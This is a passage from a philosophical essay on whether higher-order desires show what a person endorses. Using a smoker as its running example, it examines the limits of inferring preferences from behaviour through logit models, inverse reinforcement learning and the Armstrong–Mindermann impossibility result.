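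Frankfurt seems to have accepted the consequence. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005), he says that most people normally accept most of what goes on in their minds, and that they may accept a desire in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. For him, accepting a desire means giving it some place, however low, in one's order of priorities, while rejecting it means giving it no place at all. He imagines being horrified by a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, but he says it gives him no reason to shoot his son, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh.

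So a resigned Ana may give her craving some weight without thinking that it should determine whether she smokes tonight. That makes Frankfurt's later view more believable but less useful to an observer. Learning that she accepts the craving would not settle whether she endorses smoking tonight, since her health is also at stake. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, suggests that the view developed this way because Frankfurt's emphasis moved, over twenty-five years, from what a person is responsible for to an ideal of psychic health. Being at peace with oneself may well be desirable, but Ana could reach that peace by lowering her standards, and an observer trying to learn what she endorses would want to know whether she had.

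### Which question comes first

Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. For Frankfurt, a person looks over the desires she already has and decides which she wants to move her to act. Watson replies that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that they often come to value things they had no previous desire for. Suppose a friend suggests that Ana join a choir that meets on Thursdays. She has never wanted to sing, but on reflection she thinks it would be well worth doing, and so she comes to want to go. When Thursday is cold and wet, she also wants to be moved by this desire rather than by her desire to stay at home. Her reasons for wanting this are the same as her reasons for going. She does have a second-order volition, but it forms last, and her judgement about the choir explains it.

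The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) raises a puzzle that supports the same conclusion. An unwilling addict may want to be rid of his desire for heroin because he wants to be healthy, and losing the craving would help. But he wants heroin more than he wants health. By the same reasoning, he should have an even stronger desire to be rid of his desire for health, since that would help him use heroin. If second-order desires were only means to first-order ends, their strengths would just reflect those of the first-order desires, and we would learn nothing more by examining them.

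One could reply that the addict would gain little by losing his desire for health, because it never stops him from using heroin. This reply doesn't work for Ana, whose desire to abstain probably does stop her from smoking on at least some of her 20 smokeless evenings. Yet she doesn't want to lose that desire, so her wish to lose the craving must rest on something other than how strongly she wants each thing. Her judgement that smoking isn't worth it is the obvious explanation, though she may simply dislike the craving.

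Watson says only that evaluation *generally* comes first, and there are exceptions. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to act from warmth and generosity. He would be disappointed to find that he had given his friends presents out of vanity, because he cares about his motive and not only about whether they get the presents. He might therefore start by asking which motives he wants to act from. Similarly, Ana might find any craving undignified and want to be free of hers even if cigarettes were harmless.

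A second-order volition is often good evidence of what a person thinks worth doing, but it can mislead when someone wants a desire for a side benefit. The doctor wants to crave the drug because the craving would help him treat patients, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that he sees value in taking it.

### Where a higher-order desire comes from

Watson illustrates his objection about indoctrination with the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who grow up under a regime that conditions them to like the lives it has assigned them. He asks whether they might still have effective second-order volitions. If so, they act on the desires they want to act on, and they pass Frankfurt's test despite their conditioning.

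Frankfurt did not see cases like this as a problem for his view. In 1971 he allowed that one person might deliberately turn another into a willing addict, and held that both could then be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compared them to two people who turn on a light by flicking separate switches at the same moment, when either switch would have been enough. In the 2005 lectures he argued against Aristotle, who thought that people are responsible for their characters because they partly caused them. Frankfurt held that people take responsibility for a trait by accepting it as their own, whether or not they caused it, and that what matters is how they now define and manage themselves.

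He has a point, since nobody chooses their first values. If an outside origin disqualified an attitude, it would disqualify most of Ana's, including her wish to quit, which may come largely from a frightening film she saw at school. But this shows only that some outside origins are harmless. Most people would still want to distinguish a film that taught her something about lungs from a hypnotist who planted the wish while she slept.

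On John Christman's view, as Killmister summarises it, a person acts autonomously if she wouldn't feel alienated from her desire on learning where it came from. An observer could test this by telling Ana about the film, or the hypnotist, and seeing whether she still stands by the wish. The test would expose a careless manipulator, but a thorough one could also implant an indifference to origins. The citizens of *Brave New World* might not mind learning how the state made them. Two people could hold the same attitudes, give the same answers to every question about them, and differ only in their histories. If history matters to endorsement, nothing the observer learns about their present desires, at any level, will be enough to settle what they endorse.

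### Huckleberry Finn

Even when a second-order volition does express what a person endorses, it may be a worse guide than the first-order desire it opposes. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery and believes that this is wrong. He has absorbed his town's view that Jim is somebody's property, so he thinks of himself as a kind of thief and resolves to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them. He says it is a white man, and afterwards thinks he was too weak to do the right thing.

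Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts for a good reason, rather than on blind impulse, and deserves credit for it even though he doesn't know the reason is good. On her reading, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time together on the river. This moves him, though he couldn't state it as a reason and would reject it as one if he heard it.

In Frankfurt's model, Huck's sympathy is like the unwilling addict's craving, because Huck wants to act on his desire to turn Jim in but his sympathy overrides it. Watson's account has the same problem, because Huck's considered judgement is that he should turn Jim in.

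A defender of either account can reply that Huck does endorse turning Jim in, and that what he endorses is wrong. The reply works, but accepting it removes much of the reason for looking for endorsement, because someone who set out to help Huck do what he endorses would help him hand Jim over. Huck's behaviour on the raft is a better guide to what is right, and arguably also to what he cares about.

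Scanlon describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings are important but has to remind himself to consider them when he makes plans, because they don't occur to him. She might appreciate the effort and still wish that he didn't need it. Scanlon concludes that it would be odd to say that a person's spontaneous reactions don't fully belong to him. Sayre-McCord and Smith make a similar point about an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to get drunk not to move her. That desire may be central to who she is, and she could not honestly disown it. They suggest that a desire is a person's own, in one important sense, if it is stable enough to be characteristic of her, whether or not she likes it. By that test, Ana's craving is probably her own, and her wish to quit may be too.

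There is also evidence that examples about addicts make Frankfurt's model look better than it is. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Now suppose that Sandra is repelled by heroin and wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it. If rejecting a desire were enough to put it outside the true self, people should exclude her aversion too, but they tend to count it as hers. Knobe argues that people see a desire as part of someone's true self when it draws her towards what they themselves consider good. In a third version, Sandra feels drawn to one university subject but believes on reflection that she should study another, and nothing suggests that either is better. Most people then see the unreflective pull as more truly hers. Newman, De Freitas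 and Knobe (2014) argue that moral judgements about the true self also explain asymmetries in when people say that someone *values* a thing or suffers from weakness of will.

These findings concern onlookers, and Sandra may endorse the second subject whatever they think of her true self. But the findings are a reason for caution about Ana. Most people believe she would be better off without cigarettes, which makes it easy to agree that her wish to quit reflects what she endorses. If she instead gave money to beggars on 80 evenings out of 100 and wished she were harder-hearted, her desires would have the same structure, but fewer people would agree that the wish reflected what she endorsed.

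### What Lewis, Bratman and Velleman would look for

Several philosophers have tried to keep the attractive parts of Frankfurt's model while better explaining why some of a person's attitudes represent what the person endorses. Of these accounts, David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) stays closest to Frankfurt's. Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as we can. Ana wants to want to abstain, so on this account she values abstaining. Abstaining is a value if "we" would still want to want it after vividly imagining what it is like.

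To apply this, a researcher would have to find out what Ana desires to desire once she knows both kinds of life well. Ana might spend a month without cigarettes and a month with them, and say after each which desires she would like to have. But a month of smoking would strengthen the craving, which might influence her answer. The researcher would also have to exclude desires that people want only as a means. Otherwise, the doctor would count as valuing the drug.

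Watson's question about authority remains, since a desire to desire is still a desire. Lewis could answer that valuing simply is desiring to desire, and that it has no further authority. He says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admits that it comes "too close for comfort", and anyone who worries about the citizens of *Brave New World*, who are conditioned to want the lives they have, will probably agree.

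On Bratman's account, a desire is a person's own if she has a self-governing policy of treating it, or what it is for, as a justifying consideration when she decides what to do. A policy is a general intention, such as an intention to let the pleasure of a cigarette count when planning an evening. Bratman thinks such policies have the authority to settle what she endorses because they organise her life over months and years, which a passing second-order desire doesn't do. If Ana smokes only to make the craving stop, she doesn't meet his condition, because she isn't treating smoking as an end that justifies anything.

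A researcher would have to follow Ana's deliberations over many evenings to learn much about such a policy. They would look for the considerations she regularly allows to count, such as whether she chooses a restaurant because it has a terrace for smokers, and whether she mentions the pleasure of smoking when she explains her plans or leaves it out and then smokes anyway. They would also need to see whether she treats a departure from the pattern as a lapse or as a change of mind.

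Sayre-McCord and Smith pose a dilemma for Bratman about whether Ana could have a policy of treating her desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one. If she could, it is hard to see why merely acting as if it were a reason should make the desire hers. If she couldn't, then having the policy looks much like judging that the desire gives her a reason, and Bratman has come back to the kind of evaluation that Watson thought necessary.

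Killmister thinks that people can treat a desire as a reason while regarding it as unreasonable. Sally is afraid of flying but not of driving, though she knows that flying is safer. She sees the fear as an important part of who she is and would feel untrue to herself if she ignored it, so she drives to her holiday. Killmister distinguishes two kinds of endorsement. Sally endorses her fear as a reason for acting, but doesn't endorse it as reasonable. If this is right, a researcher who asked Ana only whether her craving counts as a reason wouldn't learn whether she thinks it is reasonable. A smoker who says "that's just me" may take her craving into account in every plan she makes and still think it foolish.

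Velleman starts from the more general problem of finding "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in *Agency and Alienation*). If desires and beliefs cause Ana's hand to reach for the drawer, what does *she* contribute? Velleman argues that Frankfurt's second-order volitions can't be the answer, because Ana can step back from any of them and consider whether to act on it, and she is then the one doing the considering. Only a motive she can't step back from in this way could play her part. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If Ana asked whether to go along with that desire, she would be asking for a reason, and so would already be acting on the desire. On his account, a particular motive becomes part of her will only through what he calls "a favourable response to it as a reason for acting".

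This explains authority better than any appeal to levels does, but it gives an observer little help in finding out what someone endorses. Every agent has the desire to act in accordance with reasons, so finding it in Ana wouldn't show whether she endorses smoking. A researcher would have to learn what she sees as a reason, and whether seeing it that way changes what she does. They might give her a good argument against smoking and see whether her behaviour changes with how convincing she finds it. If she is convinced but smokes as much as before, something other than her response to reasons is probably keeping her smoking.

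*Agency and Alienation* rejects Velleman's starting point and recommends looking at the agent's place in the world instead of searching for her among her mental states. But Velleman himself (2020), in *Self to Self*, denies that the self is one part of a person's psychology, made up of the traits and attitudes without which she would not be herself. What governs Ana when she governs herself may differ from what she feels ashamed of in the morning. So a researcher can't expect to locate her real self once and then read all her endorsements from it.

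### What is left of the hierarchy

People do have attitudes towards their own desires, and Frankfurt was right that these attitudes make a difference to their lives. Ana's wish to be rid of her craving may explain why she throws away half a packet of cigarettes on a Sunday and feels defeated when she smokes on Monday. Sayre-McCord and Smith criticize the hierarchical account but allow that it may capture which desires a person *willingly* owns. An observer who ignored these attitudes would miss something important about Ana.

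But an attitude doesn't gain authority just by being about another attitude. Ana's wish to quit may reflect what she endorses because she thinks smoking isn't worth it, or because she has planned around that wish for years. It may also be a lingering reaction to a frightening film, or something she picked up from friends who have all quit. The wish is a second-order desire in every case, so an analyst who added a second layer of desires to a model of Ana would still need another reason to give that layer priority over the first.

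## Fitting preferences to choices, and what the fit leaves open

The usual way of inferring preferences from data doesn't include a second layer of desires. An analyst gives each option a single score, assumes that people tend to choose options with higher scores, and looks for the scores that best match their choices. For Ana, a few lines of arithmetic give a precise number, but it is harder to say what that number measures.

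### A score for smoking

Researchers call people *noisily rational* if they usually pick the option with the highest score but sometimes pick another, and do so less often the lower it scores. The standard formula is

P(option) = exp(score of that option) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the options

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Economists know this as the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers as the softmax or Boltzmann rule. With only two options, everything depends on the gap g between their scores:

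P(smoke) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−g))

If smoking and abstaining scored the same, Ana would smoke on half her evenings. A gap of 1 in favour of smoking would raise that to 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent.

To fit the rule, the analyst finds the gap g that makes the smoker's record most probable. If she smokes with probability p each evening, a record of 80 evenings with a cigarette and 20 without has probability p^80 × (1 − p)^20. As g increases, the logarithm of this probability changes at a rate of 80 − 100p, which is the number of evenings she smoked minus the expected number. The fit is best when these are equal, at p = 0.8. The odds of smoking are then four to one, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

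With a hundred evenings of data, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.25, so gaps from about 0.9 to 1.9 fit the choices reasonably well. This assumes that one evening's choice doesn't influence the next. A thousand evenings with the same proportions would narrow the range to between 1.2 and 1.5.

The rule allows for the 20 evenings when Ana abstains, which a strict ranking of her options could not. But researchers disagree about what the noise is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that for economists, Ana always picks what is best for her that evening and only seems random because the observer can't see everything that affects her, such as a sore throat. Some work in machine learning instead treats the noise as error, which means counting the 20 evenings when Ana did what she endorses as mistakes.

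The fitted gap also has no natural unit. If the analyst doubles both the scores and the noise, the predictions stay the same, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes about models of route choice. Suppose a friend of Ana's smokes on 95 evenings in 100. The friend's fitted gap is 2.94, about twice Ana's, but she doesn't necessarily like smoking twice as much. She might like it exactly as much as Ana does and choose more consistently.

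In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) fit this rule to real people's choices. They had participants choose between two allocations, each giving a payoff from 1 to 5 to the chooser and another to a passive second player. They compared 526 formulas for scoring the allocations, and in the best one most people gave some weight to the other player's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. The researchers drew the payoffs at random to separate generosity from a dislike of inequality. In the more familiar game, where someone divides a fixed sum, giving more to a poorer partner also narrows the gap between the two players, so both motives produce the same choices. A formula with no term for generosity would then overestimate how much people dislike inequality.

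Ana's evenings resemble the fixed-sum game. Every cigarette both satisfies her craving and gives her whatever she values in smoking, and a single score for smoking combines the two.

### Choices with consequences

A cigarette tonight may also mean a cough tomorrow. *Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the fitting procedure to sequences of actions whose effects carry over. It describes a person's situation at each moment as a state, and looks for a reward function that gives each action in each state an immediate score. What drives a choice is this immediate reward plus the prospects it leads to:

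Q(state, action) = immediate reward + β × expected value of the next state

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one. The value of the next state includes everything that follows from it. The person then chooses by the softmax rule, with Q as the score.

For Ana, 1.39 is now a gap in Q, and her immediate reward could be quite different. Suppose smoking makes the next day worse by 2, and she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9. For the gap to be 1.39, the cigarette must be worth 1.39 + 1.8 = 3.19 to her at the time. If she gives tomorrow no weight, it need only be worth 1.39. Her record is the same either way, so the analyst usually has to assume a value for β before estimating how much she enjoys smoking.

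To fit a reward function, the analyst guesses one, computes how a noisily rational person with those rewards would behave, compares that with the record, and adjusts the guess. One common version compares totals, such as the miles people drove on motorways and the miles the model predicts. For Ana's single choice, the difference is again 80 − 100p.

Rawat and Rust's survey shows that economists and computer scientists arrived at nearly the same model independently. Early researchers used it to predict taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and got almost 80 per cent of the held-out trips right. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

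Inferring people's rewards is useful for predicting what they will do when circumstances change. If circumstances stay the same, copying the pattern of their past behaviour is enough. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and the tax has varied little, so past sales alone couldn't show how people would respond to a much lower one. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used those estimates to simulate the lower tax. A reward function also lets a machine pursue a person's aims better than the person does, but only if the function describes those aims correctly.

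Current work uses more ambitious labels for what it estimates. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of values relevant to a situation. They estimate how far each action serves each value, then how much weight each person gives each value. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. But the method assumes that agents' behaviour is "primarily guided by values". If Ana's evenings were the data, it would therefore treat her craving as a value.

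### One number, two smokers

Two versions of Ana could smoke equally often for different reasons. The contented Ana likes smoking 1.39 more than abstaining and has no wish to change. The conflicted Ana values abstaining 1 more than smoking, but feels a pull of 2.39 towards the cigarette. If value and pull add up, her net gap is also −1 + 2.39 = 1.39, so both women smoke with a probability of 80 per cent every evening. Infinitely many other combinations of value and pull give the same sum and the same probability. Observing more evenings would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it is value and how much is pull.

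The estimate therefore measures the combined effect of everything that moves Ana. In Watson's terms, it describes her motivational system but not her valuational one. An assistant that maximised the fitted score would keep the drawer stocked for either woman, and the conflicted Ana would have reason to complain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that fitting preferences is not a welfare analysis unless there is a reason to interpret the learned reward as a measure of welfare.

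The two Anas would behave differently if the pull disappeared. The contented Ana would still smoke on 80 evenings, while the conflicted Ana, left with only her preference for abstaining, would smoke on about 27. An experimenter could test which one Ana is by giving her a drug that stops cravings. If she cut down to about 27 evenings, that would be good evidence of conflict, provided the drug changed neither her opinion of smoking nor her enjoyment of it. But someone who thought Ana was contented could say that the drug had just made smoking less enjoyable. To interpret the experiment, one must already know which part of her motivation the drug affects.

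### What a change of surroundings can settle

Even if Ana were perfectly rational, her choices would not determine a unique reward function. We can change any reward function by assigning each state an arbitrary number h, then adding β × h for the state an action leads to and subtracting h for the state it starts from. Over a sequence of evenings, each addition cancels the next subtraction, so her total reward changes only by the h of the state she began in. Her choices can't affect that amount, so she has no reason to behave differently.

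Suppose h is 5 when there is a packet of cigarettes in the house and 0 when there isn't. The altered rewards describe someone who gets a thrill from buying cigarettes and suffers when she runs out, whereas the original rewards might include neither feeling. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that a rational agent's behaviour determines its rewards only up to such a term, however rich the data.

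Some rewards fit a person's choices perfectly without explaining them. An analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For Ana, that gives −0.22 for smoking and −1.61 for abstaining, a gap of 1.39. These rewards only restate how often she does each.

Watching people in different environments helps distinguish between preferences that fit the same choices. If a shop began delivering cigarettes automatically, someone who enjoyed buying them would respond differently from someone who only wanted to have them. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. But the proof applies only to people who choose by the assumed rule. If that rule is in question, adding environments may not be enough.

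### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They model the person as a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases, blind spots and lapses. Her policy π specifies what she would do in every possible state. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

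They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that he already knows the whole policy. In their simplest setting, a policy gives one action for each state, so Ana's states would have to include anything that affects whether she smokes, such as a cough, a visitor or a bad day at work. The observer then knows exactly when she will smoke and only has to find the right planner and reward.

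He can't, because for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Everything Ana does is therefore compatible with her wanting to smoke, to abstain or to become an astronaut. The second half of the theorem, which is just as easy to prove, is that any planner that can produce her behaviour does so for some reward.

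Armstrong and Mindermann then prove that some particular pairs are compatible. In the first, an *indifferent planner* always produces Ana's policy, and her reward is zero for everything. She wants nothing, and smokes on 80 evenings because her planner produces that policy whatever the reward.

A *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If we model Ana as a greedy planner who gets a reward of 1 for the action she takes in each state and 0 for any other, all her choices are perfectly rational. The model implies that she wanted to smoke on exactly the 80 evenings when she smoked and to abstain on the other 20, so she could not have had a lapse.

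The *anti-greedy planner* picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward. If the reward is −1 for each thing Ana does and 0 for the alternatives, this planner fits her choices but implies that she fails to do what she wants every night. She wanted to abstain on the 80 evenings she smoked and to smoke on the 20 she didn't. An assistant acting on this model would hide her cigarettes when she was about to smoke and urge her to smoke when she was about to abstain.

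These pairs are absurd, but the same method works on a sensible pair. The planner −p reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. If p and R are compatible with a person's behaviour, so are −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel. For example, the conflicted Ana values abstaining by 1, and her planner adds a pull of 2.39 towards smoking. A reversed Ana values *smoking* by 1, and her planner turns that into −1 before adding the same pull. Both smoke on 80 evenings out of 100, but an assistant that faithfully served one of them would do the worst thing for the other.

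Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage from a wrong guess by *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would have earned. They borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved about agents that receive corrupted rewards. If any reward function is possible, for every policy there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

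For example, suppose that on a single evening an assistant must either stock Ana's drawer or empty it, and that the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. If the assistant always stocks the drawer, it risks a regret of 2, the greatest possible, because she may have wanted it empty. Tossing a coin reduces its expected regret to 1 whichever she wanted, and no other strategy guarantees less. So in the worst case, the assistant can do no better than to ignore everything it has seen her do. The bound means that the assistant can't rule out a large mistake, but such a mistake may still be unlikely.

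### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists face similar problems all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they generally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that the hypothesis that Ana tries to fail every night isn't needlessly complicated, even though it seems to be.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward reproduces Ana's policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. But each absurd pair is just that program plus a brief instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does, and pick the highest", so all three are close to the minimum. A sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the original, because flipping the signs also adds only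 a brief instruction.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language in which such instructions are short. The general version is only semi-formal, because it assumes that the instructions are short in any "reasonable" language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account of Ana had the code 0 and every other account took a million characters. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't seem to help, though they only sketch a proof of this.

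Their remaining claim, that the account people would find sensible is *more* complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. They argue that this account must describe human biases in great detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also specify what counts as a bias, and people's views on that differ between cultures and change with the wording of the question. And thinkers have long looked for a simple recipe without success.

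This is the weakest part of the case. These considerations suggest that the sensible account is complicated, but the case depends on whether it is more complicated than the shortest program for Ana's behaviour. If her behaviour comes from certain wants and a certain weakness for cigarettes, the shortest program might work by describing exactly those. The absurd pairs would then have to include the sensible account and add to it.

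One could also object that simplicity hasn't been discredited in physics, even though a physicist could describe the universe by a single law saying that precisely these events occur. But physicists can often be satisfied with any theory that predicts well, whereas someone who wants to help Ana has to know which part of the theory is her aim. Physicists can also vary the starting conditions and see what happens under the same laws, but nobody can give Ana a new aim and keep her planner fixed without first knowing which part is the aim and which is the planner.

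Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does little to establish what Ana wants. The sign-flipped account might need a few extra symbols. If it were five bits longer, the usual way of weighting programs by length would make it 32 times less probable. No observation of her behaviour would ever change those odds, and they are a weak basis for deciding whether to hide someone's cigarettes. Simplicity also seems to favour the wrong account when the choice is between the contented and the conflicted Ana, because it takes only one number to say that she likes smoking by 1.39 and two to say that she values abstaining but feels a pull to smoke.

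### What she says is behaviour too

Ana's words alone don't settle what she wants. A policy covers everything a person does, including talking, so the theorem applies to her words as much as to her smoking. Ana says she wishes she didn't smoke, and the contented smoker presumably doesn't say this, but the greedy account can explain the difference by giving Ana a reward of 1 for saying that she wants to quit. People do sometimes say such things for the sake of saying them, for instance to a doctor.

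The observer can treat her words as evidence of what she wants only by assuming that she is sincere, that she knows what she wants, and that her words should count for more than her actions on this subject. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a person's aim and as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

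Nobody could understand anyone else without this assumption. But it comes in different versions, and an analyst has to choose whether to go by what Ana says at nine in the evening or what she says at breakfast.

It can be safe to assume what someone is aiming for. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. By assuming that they do, the researchers could use the players' serves to infer what they mistakenly believed about their chances. Ana's aim, by contrast, is in doubt.

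### Do people already know how to do this?

In practice, people constantly judge one another's aims and errors, and they often agree. In the blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In the post's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Perhaps she wants the money and infers from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she loves him, wants to flatter him by losing, and infers from his confident manner that he has the winning cards.

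To settle the matter, most of us would watch how Alice behaves around Bob on other days or listen to what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong argues that this works only because we already assume so much about people. Alice could love Bob and still act exactly like a money-lover in every situation, though we would hardly recognise her as human. He proposes finding out which assumptions people make about each other and building those into the method.

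A commenter objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Someone who studies how Ana's friends interpret her has only the friends' behaviour to go on, and the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think the problem was insoluble. He suggested looking inside the person, since a poker program that calculates from the cards differs internally from one that calculates from Bob's manner, even if both make the same moves. To do this, the observer must know what the parts of the program stand for. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data aren't good enough to do it for a human brain.

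People can also agree about what others prefer and be wrong. Stanley and colleagues asked participants to make their own choices and predict each other's. The predictors rightly expected people to put themselves first. But they also expected people to mind being worse off than the other player more than being better off, and the choices suggested the opposite.

And if nearly everyone agrees that Ana's smoking is the error, Knobe's findings suggest that this may mostly show that they disapprove of cigarettes.

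### How much must an observer assume?

The theorem allows any planner, including ones that ignore rewards or seek out the worst outcomes. Excluding such planners because real people are not like that is itself a normative assumption, but a mild one that few would dispute. It doesn't help with Ana, though, because the contented smoker and the conflicted one are both ordinary people. An observer who had eliminated every absurd planner would still have to choose between them.

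Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few modest restrictions would be enough to learn both an agent's rewards and its way of planning from its behaviour. They simulated agents moving around a grid where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small reward on the way to a larger one. The researchers trained a neural network to infer the rewards and the planner from this behaviour. They then ran an optimal planner on the learned rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

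They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption alone wasn't enough, because it doesn't exclude the sign-flipped explanation, and planning with the learned rewards earned about 3 per cent of the maximum. When they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, so that learning started from a nearly rational model of the agents, the figure rose to 86 per cent. When they instead provided the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, it was about 90 per cent on the rest. Assuming noisy rationality, without trying to learn the planner, gave 80 per cent.

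In the paper's appendix, the version that recovered almost nothing of the true rewards was better at predicting what the agents would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the optimal agent, it was right 72 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the version that started from near-rationality. An analyst who judged the models by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one whose rewards were useless.

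So modest restrictions can be enough, at least for simulated agents in a small grid. The restriction that helped most there was the assumption that the agent is close to rational. That assumption works well for someone finding her way across a town but poorly for someone with a craving, so it would mislead an observer about Ana. The observer would have to conclude from her 80 cigarettes in 100 evenings that she likes smoking.

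It is more promising to tell the observer some of Ana's aims in advance. If he knows that she wants to catch her morning train and pay her bills on time, he can see how she goes wrong and look for the same pattern in her smoking. But she may be punctual and careful with money, yet unable to resist a cigarette. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

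*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that people's values support one another. Someone who wants to go to work and see her friends will also want not to have the flu, and an observer can infer this without ever seeing her avoid it. Similarly, if Ana has taken up running and worries about her lungs, she has reason to value not smoking. This evidence is useful and draws on more of her life than the kitchen drawer. But the inference assumes that she values the means to her ends, and her other ends, such as relaxing after work, may favour the cigarette.

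Other researchers have asked how accurate the assumptions need to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before an analyst using that model draws the wrong conclusion about rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error about how someone chooses can produce a large error about what she wants. But it also shows that, under some further assumptions, the error about rewards is at most proportional to the error about choice. In the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better estimates of their rewards.

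If errors fade with practice, an observer might wait until they do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove that some methods recover the rewards in certain settings, and that in others no method can be guaranteed to do so. But Ana has been smoking for years and shows no sign of learning to do what she endorses.

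As of late 2026, researchers were still asking whether biases can be identified from behaviour at all. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people who learn more from good news than from bad while using an AI system. Someone with this bias can behave exactly like an unbiased person whose environment has different rewards. Passive observation can't distinguish the two, so the paper turns to active intervention. Rawat and Rust survey economics and machine learning and find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

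Modelling a person's biases may be worth the effort. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from her behaviour. But when the analyst's model of the bias was correct, irrational behaviour revealed more about the person's rewards than rational behaviour did, because it varied more with what she wanted. To apply this to Ana, the analyst would need to know how cravings affect choices before looking at hers.

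## Correcting for mistakes and weak will

An analyst who thinks she knows what mistakes people make can build those mistakes into the planner and then solve for the rewards. For Ana, the obvious mistake to include is *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over anything that happens later.

### Tonight and a week from now

Suppose that a cigarette gives Ana 6 units of enjoyment at the time and costs her 10 units later, in coughing and worse health, and that she weights anything later by 0.5. When she decides tonight, only the cost lies in the future:

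6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1

The sum is positive, so she smokes. When she decides a week ahead, the enjoyment lies in the future too:

0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2

So she plans to abstain. When the evening comes, she smokes anyway, although she has learned nothing new and enjoys the cigarette no more than she expected.

Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal. If Ana gave each day 0.9 of the weight of the day before, moving the whole episode a week later would multiply both the enjoyment and the downside by about 0.48. Their sum would shrink but keep its sign, so she would stick to her plan.

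The analyst can therefore use the reversal to put an upper limit on the weight, which we can call w. Ana smokes tonight, so her enjoyment exceeds w times the cost. She plans to abstain next week, so her enjoyment is less than the full cost. Both can hold only if w is below 1.

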